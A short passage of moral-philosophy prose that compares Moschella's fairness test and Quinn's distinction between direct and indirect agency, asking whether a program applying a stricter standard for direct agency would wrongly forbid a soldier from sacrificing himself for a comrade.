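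Moschella's fairness test and Quinn's distinction could each still forbid the push. But under Quinn's distinction, the soldier's jump is also direct agency, because he deliberately involves himself in stopping the blast. A program that applied the higher standard for direct agency to every case might forbid him to die for one comrade, unless it took into account that he chose to do it.
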